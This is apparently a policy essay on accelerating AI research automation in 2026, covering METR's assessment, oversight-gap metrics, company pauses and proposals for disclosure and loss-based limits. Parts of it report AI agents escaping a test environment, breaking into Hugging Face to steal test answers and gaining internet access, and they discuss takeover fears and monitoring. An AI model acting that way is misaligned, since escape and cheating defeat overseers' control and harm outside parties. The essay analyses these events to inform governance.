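METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on.

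The measured pace of progress also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Internal models make that argument hard to defend. A rival or government that relied on public releases could therefore miss the acceleration.

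Anthropic and METR also described the size of the acceleration differently. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company estimated a factor slightly under 2 but thought it plausible that the true factor was higher than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to establish whether the factor is above or below 2.

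Progress can also double in speed without becoming self-sustaining, and an acceleration that will fade can look the same in its first year as one that will sustain itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a bottleneck may not be obvious until research runs into it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that few people saw electricity supply as a constraint until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

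### Why the same data fit opposite forecasts

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on the CSET workshop on automated research. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levelled off much earlier.

New data may not settle whether to expect an explosion or a plateau, because people on both sides expect to see the same things up to a point. Someone who thinks AI will stall on research judgement still expects it to write more code, complete longer tasks and score higher on tests. Suppose a person who expects an explosion would have given a 90 percent chance that AI would be writing most of a leading laboratory's code by now, and a person who expects a plateau would have given 80 percent. Someone undecided who learns that this has happened should raise their probability of an explosion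 only from 50 to 53 percent.

METR's assessment has the same limitation, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to improve quickly. Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and calculates that the acceleration, simply extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year. All three can accept the factor of two and still disagree about what comes next.

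Data can still change minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The assessment is good evidence against the view that AI has barely affected research so far, but much weaker evidence about whether the effect will lead to further acceleration.

Evidence on open-ended research would be more useful for judging between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau, because they disagree about whether AI will learn to do it. It would be evidence against a plateau if agents began to pass shadow evaluations regularly, and against an explosion if several more generations of models failed in the same ways while their scores on other tests kept rising.

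### How a bottleneck can hide the threshold

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does every research task it can do 100 times as fast as a person, people do the rest at their usual speed, and no task can be skipped.

| Share of the work that AI can do | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
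| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Consider two hypothetical laboratories that have each automated 80 percent of their AI research. At the first, people still check code, which the next model will be able to do. At the second, people still decide which large experiments are worth running, which no model built with current methods will be able to do. Both laboratories work 4.8 times as fast as before, their AI writes the same share of the code, and their staff give the same survey answers, so none of these measurements shows which laboratory is closer to automating the rest.

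The first laboratory seems to have a long way to go because a single bottleneck holds back everything else. When the next model removes it, research speeds up about twentyfold with almost no warning. Code review at Anthropic might be such a bottleneck. In a test on past incidents on Anthropic's website, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users.

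The second laboratory is stuck, because making its AI ten times faster again would raise its overall speed only from 4.8 to 5. It would still look close to the threshold if its automated share had risen from almost nothing to 80 percent in little more than a year, as Claude's share of Anthropic's code did. An observer who extended that trend would expect full automation within months. Even if the laboratory did automate the last fifth, progress would slow down again unless the returns to research were high enough.

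Real research is less rigid than this, since people can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. But the example shows why a racer can't work out the remaining distance from how much AI already does. It would also need to know whether the next model can do the work that is left, and it may learn this only by building the model.

### Whether a racer could see that caution had become urgent

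None of these measurements can reliably warn a racer that the self-improvement threshold is close. Task tests become less precise as models improve, counts of code and running time can rise without more research getting done, and measuring the speed of progress reveals an acceleration only after it has begun. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which research speeds up enormously inside a company while outsiders see little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

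A racer could still learn that its safeguards were falling behind. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures, several of which concern oversight rather than capability. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. To track this gap, a company could record how its researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions it leaves to AI, how many errors in AI-written work reach later stages, and how often an AI works against its instructions.

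Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure is enough and recommend reading them together. If a company leaves more high-stakes decisions to AI while finding more defects in AI-written work, it has reason to slow down wherever the threshold is. Another of their measures, the share of research spending that goes on computers instead of people, is hard to interpret alone because it rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when chips become more expensive or a company raises money for a new data centre.

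The oversight gap is easier to observe than the threshold because both of its components exist today. However, it cannot substitute for the threshold, because a laboratory could have poor oversight while far from the threshold, or check its current models thoroughly and cross the threshold with the next one. Chan and colleagues also note that companies have published little data of this kind, and that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss errors made by AI.

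Any warning also has to arrive in time. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. By then, the models in question were at least 16 weeks old. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32.

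## How AI companies and governments have behaved

The race models predict that developers will spend more than they would if they decided together. The experiments with a hidden threshold suggest that people hold back too little or start too late. We can compare both predictions with what AI companies did in 2026, when they borrowed and built on an enormous scale, warned that automated research might advance faster than they could control it, and paused some of their own work.

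### The scale of the spending

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ranks data-centre construction among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. He estimates that it has so far raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

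The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November, the Bank of England warned that such borrowing adds to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Trouble at one firm can then spread more easily to the others. The Bank also thought share prices still looked high on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

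The Bank was worried about who would be hurt if those profits didn't arrive. That concern is separate from whether companies built too early, and the forecasting record suggests they didn't. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

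An investor who relied on the superforecasters would therefore have built too little. But Todd also found that company leaders, who decide how much to spend, had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who forecasts revenue and test scores accurately can still misjudge self-improvement.

### When spending is a bet on the threshold

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. A company that expects to earn $11 billion from selling AI services will build one even if it thinks the self-improvement threshold doesn't exist. A company that expects to earn only $9 billion needs another reason, such as a 1 percent chance of the data centre winning it a $100 billion prize. Both companies build the same data centre, so an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing what sales they expected.

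The way companies raise money is weak evidence of what their investors expect. Shareholders would profit from a huge prize, but bondholders get only interest and repayment, however well the borrower does. People who lend to a cloud company therefore expect ordinary revenue to repay them, though not necessarily revenue from AI, since the largest cloud companies have other profitable businesses.

Spending on automating research is more closely related to the threshold. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. But research agents also help a company release better products sooner, so even this spending could pay for itself without a threshold.

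Profits don't show whether companies spend too much either. Both firms in the patent race example made money by racing, though less than if both had held back. Developers over-invest in this sense if they spend more than they would if their rivals slowed down too. A stock market crash would not prove that they had. In 2026 several developers began to talk publicly about what they would do if their rivals also slowed down.

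### From an option to slow down to a call for pacing

On 4 June, Anthropic published figures on research automation and called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, saw reason to believe that some models could be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years. Anthropic did not announce a slowdown, but it promised research on the systems that a credible pause would require (reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

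On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives its full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

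The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had talked to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The statement concerns automated research and doesn't mention the breach, but Nolan describes widespread alarm about it inside the laboratories. Some people may have signed because of research automation and others because of the breach.

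On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for development to slow immediately, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he argued that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend) would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet.

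Amodei also said he had not wanted to slow down earlier because the models of 2023 could not act, deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms find caution most attractive near the start. The difference is that safety in their model improves at a steady rate whatever the firms do, whereas Amodei thinks safety researchers need capable models to study, which would mean a developer can be cautious too early.

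### How rivals answered

Three of Amodei's main competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, endorsed it first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman later said that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be.

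Others objected. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted each company to ensure its own safety because each had the incentive and ability to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, thought market forces were enough. In Conitzer's game, Zuckerberg's position amounts to believing that a player's own carelessness would harm it so much that it will hold back without an agreement.

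When competitors agree that they should all go slower, they are describing the over-investment that the race models predict. Their agreement is more direct evidence of it than any spending total. But the endorsements required almost no sacrifice, so even a developer that intended to keep racing could have made them. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

### What set off the pauses

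On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had already paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the contrast as a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

The table lists the main restrictions that both companies adopted in 2026. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Astra was then OpenAI's most advanced forthcoming model.

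| Date | Restriction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training, then restores it with tighter limits | Agents had compromised its research systems |
| From late July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts Astra to more secure research systems | Early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking |
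| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and delays training its next model | Concern about recursive self-improvement |

None of OpenAI's restrictions followed a measurement of research automation, though those of 7 August followed a measurement of a different danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the breach and Astra's hacking ability as the two developments behind the company's changes, and mentions rapid progress in internal research only as adding urgency. OpenAI published detailed figures on research automation on 6 September but did not pause again until two weeks later, after another containment failure,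 which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI's first pause was also narrow. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Even so, OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, took about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

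OpenAI would not have paused alone if racing had been its dominant strategy. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that companies don't slow down voluntarily without good reason, because doing so worsens their position. But OpenAI may have acted out of self-interest. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Carrying on as before after losing control of its agents could also have damaged its customers' trust. The pause therefore shows that developers will sometimes slow down without an agreement, but not that they would do so to protect others.

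### The first limit aimed at self-improvement

Anthropic's November measures are the most clearly connected to research automation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement and described the company's own measures as first steps towards them. The measures came 25 days after METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though Amodei had made the general argument in September. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days.

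A 14-day wait before using a new model hardly slows a company whose models improve gradually. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did, the wait sets the company back by an amount of work that the new model can do in 2.3 days. If the new model makes research five times as fast, it needs 11 days to make up the lost work. The wait therefore has more effect as the feedback loop gets stronger. It also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, which in Ord's analysis prevents growth from becoming infinite by any fixed date.

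The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 days, the proposed legal minimum, would add 360.

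Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and that the driver should stop. A car that slows down but keeps going will still reach the edge, so slowing helps only if the driver uses the time to locate the edge or improve the brakes. The benefit of pacing therefore depends on how much safety research a company completes in the time it gains, and a 14-day wait doesn't guarantee any.

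Anthropic first restricted research automation almost six months after warning about it in June. OpenAI shut down its training service before telling the public about the breach. An intrusion gives a company something specific to fix, but a company can't tell from a rising share of AI-written code when to stop. Whether six months was too long depends on where the threshold is. By Amodei's account, though, the acceleration that Anthropic's restriction was meant to limit had already begun in the summer.

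### Where the computing power went

A company that restricts work on one model still owns the chips. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules on Astra on 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of that fall. These figures, which OpenAI published in September, imply the following shares:

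| Models | Computing power before | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Anyone watching only the total would have seen it fall by about 2 percent and might have concluded that nothing had happened.

OpenAI said the pattern was consistent with substitution, and that its researchers reported finding other uses for computing power they could no longer use on Astra. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. They also exclude the shutdown of 20 July, which did sharply reduce the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Chips may stand idle for a while when a company stops a whole activity, but researchers can move to another model if only one is restricted.

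How much the August rules slowed OpenAI depends on what researchers studied with the other models. If they used the freed computing power to test safeguards, the company gained safety and lost little. If they used it to develop training methods that also work on Astra, much of the progress may have been delayed by only a few weeks. In the race models, a firm's speed is a single number, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a firm can slow down by one measure and hardly at all by another. A rival or inspector who wanted to confirm a slowdown would need to know what the firm was using its chips for.

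### What published speed-up figures did

If disclosure intensified the race, rivals should have sped up after Anthropic published its figures in June or OpenAI published its own in September. No developer has publicly given either set of figures as a reason for going faster, though a company that sped up because of them would have little reason to admit it. The clearest example of good news spurring on a rival is still OpenAI starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which it did in response to a rumour about mathematics, not published figures.

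There is a little more evidence that disclosure encourages restraint. Six days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, Anthropic's Amodei argued for slowing down and cited it as a sign that self-improvement was beginning across the industry. Anthropic likewise pointed to its own June research when it endorsed the staff statement. But OpenAI kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in the same publication where it admitted that it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

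The US government reacted more strongly to hacking than to research automation. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in early summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials found it had similar capabilities. After further incidents, members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

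President Trump was less worried and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September he and six large technology companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The companies had asked throughout the summer for tools to slow down together, but the government left each of them to decide for itself whether to do so.

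China's reaction is harder to judge. The American and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts like those of the American executives. Chinese developers were already closing the gap, so their continued progress isn't evidence that they reacted to the figures. Showing a reaction would require evidence that their spending or research plans changed soon after a disclosure.

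One Chinese institution responded publicly to Anthropic's June call. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) appeared within two weeks and drew attention to the timing of the company's stock market filing. It also said Anthropic had called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause, when Anthropic had asked only for the option to do so. A single university centre can't speak for China's government or companies, but its response is consistent with the worry that a rival will discount a warning from a company it distrusts.

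Between June and November, the companies' figures on research automation appeared alongside serious hacking incidents, government restrictions on new models, preparations for stock market listings and an election campaign. Any of these could have influenced a decision to slow down. Research automation rose throughout the year, while OpenAI stopped abruptly after each failure of containment, so automation alone can't explain when it stopped, though it may have made the company more willing to stop. In August, Anthropic also had fast-rising automation but had suffered less severe incidents, and it did not pause. This too suggests that the breach mattered more than the automation, but the comparison is weak because the two companies differ in many other ways. A large jump in published research automation during a few months with few other major events would be a much better test of the effect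 of disclosure.

### Self-interest in the calls for slowing

Critics had doubted Anthropic's motives since June. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the company did not want a pause and was preparing investors for its listing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of issuing warnings while racing ahead. In September he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would prove they wanted rules to protect them from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

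The leader of a race has a special reason to want everyone to slow down, because an equal slowdown preserves its lead. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a rule to remove this advantage. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard, who opposes slowing down, noted that Anthropic was doing the reverse. Anthropic's 14-day wait in November was a brief version of the first half of his rule.

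Having a motive doesn't make a warning false, as the Army and Navy's low missile estimates showed. A better test is what the companies gave up. Anthropic gave up nothing by making its June call. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Anthropic announced the waiting period and the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading on 19 November, when it no longer needed to impress investors before its listing.

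That counts somewhat against Marcus's explanation, but the measures may not have been much of a sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they don't seem to have expected the company to lose its lead because of a six-week delay.

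## Proposals to publish measurements and tie slowdowns to them

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which figures on research automation to publish and when. Several groups, including OpenAI, want this reporting to become regular, and some also want developers to slow down when the figures reach an agreed level.

### Who would report what

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rate each of their proposed metrics by how much it would reveal. They expect companies to share test results willingly, at least when the results are good. For four metrics that would reveal more, they suggest confidential reports to government: how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how often it tries to subvert the company's research, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of its research budget it spends on computers.

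Participants in CSET's workshop generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about making it compulsory. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system, with detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public. They also warn that a strict legal duty could backfire, because companies that already tell government agencies some things informally might start letting their lawyers decide what to share.

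In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that companies voluntarily publish figures on research automation. It wants Congress to require them to disclose only how they manage the risks, what incidents occur, and what values and rules they train their models to follow.

OpenAI goes further towards mandatory reporting. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers publicly report how they track progress towards self-improvement and share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI. In September the company wrote that it and others "should be required to publicly track" this progress.

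| Proposal | What companies would report | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Use of AI in major decisions, subversion, computing power, spending | Government, in confidence | Surveys at each major decision; other data regularly |
| CSET workshop | Indicators such as the gap between internal and released models | Details to government, summaries to the public | Left open |
| Institute for Progress | Automation figures voluntarily; risk management and incidents by law | Mainly the public | Incidents within 72 hours under one bill it discusses |
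| OpenAI | Progress towards self-improvement, and safeguards | The public and CAISI | Annual audits and "periodic" technical assessments |

The proposals are vaguest about how often companies should measure their progress. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes annual audits to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but it doesn't specify how often the technical assessments should happen.

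The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. For example, assessors can't compare companies until someone develops a common way to measure self-improvement, which the blueprint asks CAISI to do. The blueprint's duty to report incidents covers "deployed" models. Seven weeks after publishing the blueprint, OpenAI discovered that unreleased models had broken out of a test environment. Whether the duty would have applied depends on whether internal use counts as deployment.

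### Thresholds the companies have set themselves

The largest developers already have safety frameworks that define levels of research automation and set out what the company must do when each is reached. The table lists the levels in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company | Threshold | Evidence | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Capability tests | Sufficient safeguards before release |
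| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | An AI better than human research scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the speed of progress | The company's own estimates, with some outside review | Safeguards that the company defends in a risk report |
| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up progress substantially, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Early-warning tests | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

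The two OpenAI responses come from the general rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. They don't require a permanent stop. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at a Critical level, for its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats this as a reason for stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

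A company could cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is about level with Anthropic's own threshold but well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's. A company told that a rival had "crossed its self-improvement threshold" would learn little without knowing whose definition the rival used.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months is noticed too late. Seven months at that speed would produce almost three years of progress at the 2024 rate. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models, and that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no outsider evaluated. The post proposes a halt when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent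 body, reaches two months. A horizon of one work week that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that threshold in about 11 months.

### Whether the law reaches internal models

Companies use new models for research before releasing them, so laws that apply only when a model goes on sale would miss much research automation.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a framework that applies to internal models. But the Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that its models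 had broken into other companies' systems.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, they don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not apply at all to internal use outside the EU. A company can still cover such use voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

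Two bills in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Of these laws and bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a legal threshold for research automation, though companies could dispute at length what "materially" means.

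### The case for publication

Supporters of publishing measurements expect it to warn governments earlier of a speed-up inside a company. Sceptics reply that figures such as hiring and spending lag behind such a speed-up. Toner and colleagues agree that data from inside companies lags, but think the time AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing ideas, might show when it will reach the hardest tasks.

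Publication could also prevent false alarms. In August 2026 Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's tests of released models showed no recent speed-up. The Institute for Progress cites both results. If companies published the scores of their internal models and the computing power used to train them, outsiders could check whether the difference came from unreleased models, larger training runs or automation. But publication could also cause false alarms if people treated an impressive figure, such as the number of hours that agents run, as a measure of progress.

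The other hope is that published measurements will provide a shared trigger, because companies can't agree to slow down at a certain point unless they can all recognise it. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that without shared measurements, developers may compete harder and find it more difficult to tell when they need more safeguards. Critics of the blueprint could answer that a shared measure would also let everyone see how close the race is.

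### What rivals could learn

If a company reports that AI now designs most of its successful experiments, its rivals learn that this is possible and may try to do the same. The Institute for Progress replies that most leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the general technical trends already, and that companies could still withhold specific breakthroughs. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that some of the evidence is more sensitive than general trends.

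Published figures may also reveal that the leader is only slightly ahead, which can make a decisive race more dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing industry-wide totals to hide each company's position, but this works badly with few companies. Suppose two developers learn that the average share of research done by AI at their companies is 40 percent. A developer whose own figure is 30 percent can work out that its rival's is 50. With three developers, it could calculate only the average of the other two.

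Companies might also manipulate the figures. If a high figure triggered a slowdown, a company would have reason to keep it low, for instance by having an employee formally approve each decision that an AI had in effect made. Supporters of publication answer that several measures together are harder to fake than one, and that outsiders can check them. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares these outside checks to financial audits. Investors trust Walmart's reported income mainly because auditors examine it, and would trust it much less if the law required only disclosure.

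The public and outside scientists need to know enough about where the threshold lies to judge whether self-sustaining progress is likely, and publishing the methods lets them find mistakes. A regulator also needs to know how close each company is to the threshold, so that it can decide which ones to inspect. Rivals in an agreement mainly need to know whether the others are complying, and a statement that the limit was not exceeded may be enough.

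Confidential reporting to a regulator keeps a narrow lead from becoming public, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator, and the regulator has to understand the reports. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside AI companies. Rivals could reassure each other sooner by reporting directly to one another, but they would reveal their most useful secrets to the competitors best able to use them.

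### Prediction error as a shared limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The score is called loss and falls as prediction improves; perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thinks the need for shared safety standards is urgent enough to justify this.

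*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can monitor AI better, such as with a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down.

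Davidmanheim objects that different companies' scores are not comparable. Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose one company's model uses 1.3 tokens per word with a loss of 0.76 per token, and another's uses 1.6 tokens per word with a loss of 0.62 per token. Both have a loss of about 0.99 per word, so they predict equally well, but only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per word or per character would solve this problem, but the scores would still not be comparable because each company tests its models on its own private code. A common test text would be fairer, but companies might train on it, deliberately or by accident.

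Developers could also keep improving their models without lowering the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan made this objection on 4 December. He noted that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 gained its advantage in later training. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

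Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, a two-year limit on loss would still allow about a year's worth of normal progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into later training.

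### How a conditional slowdown would work

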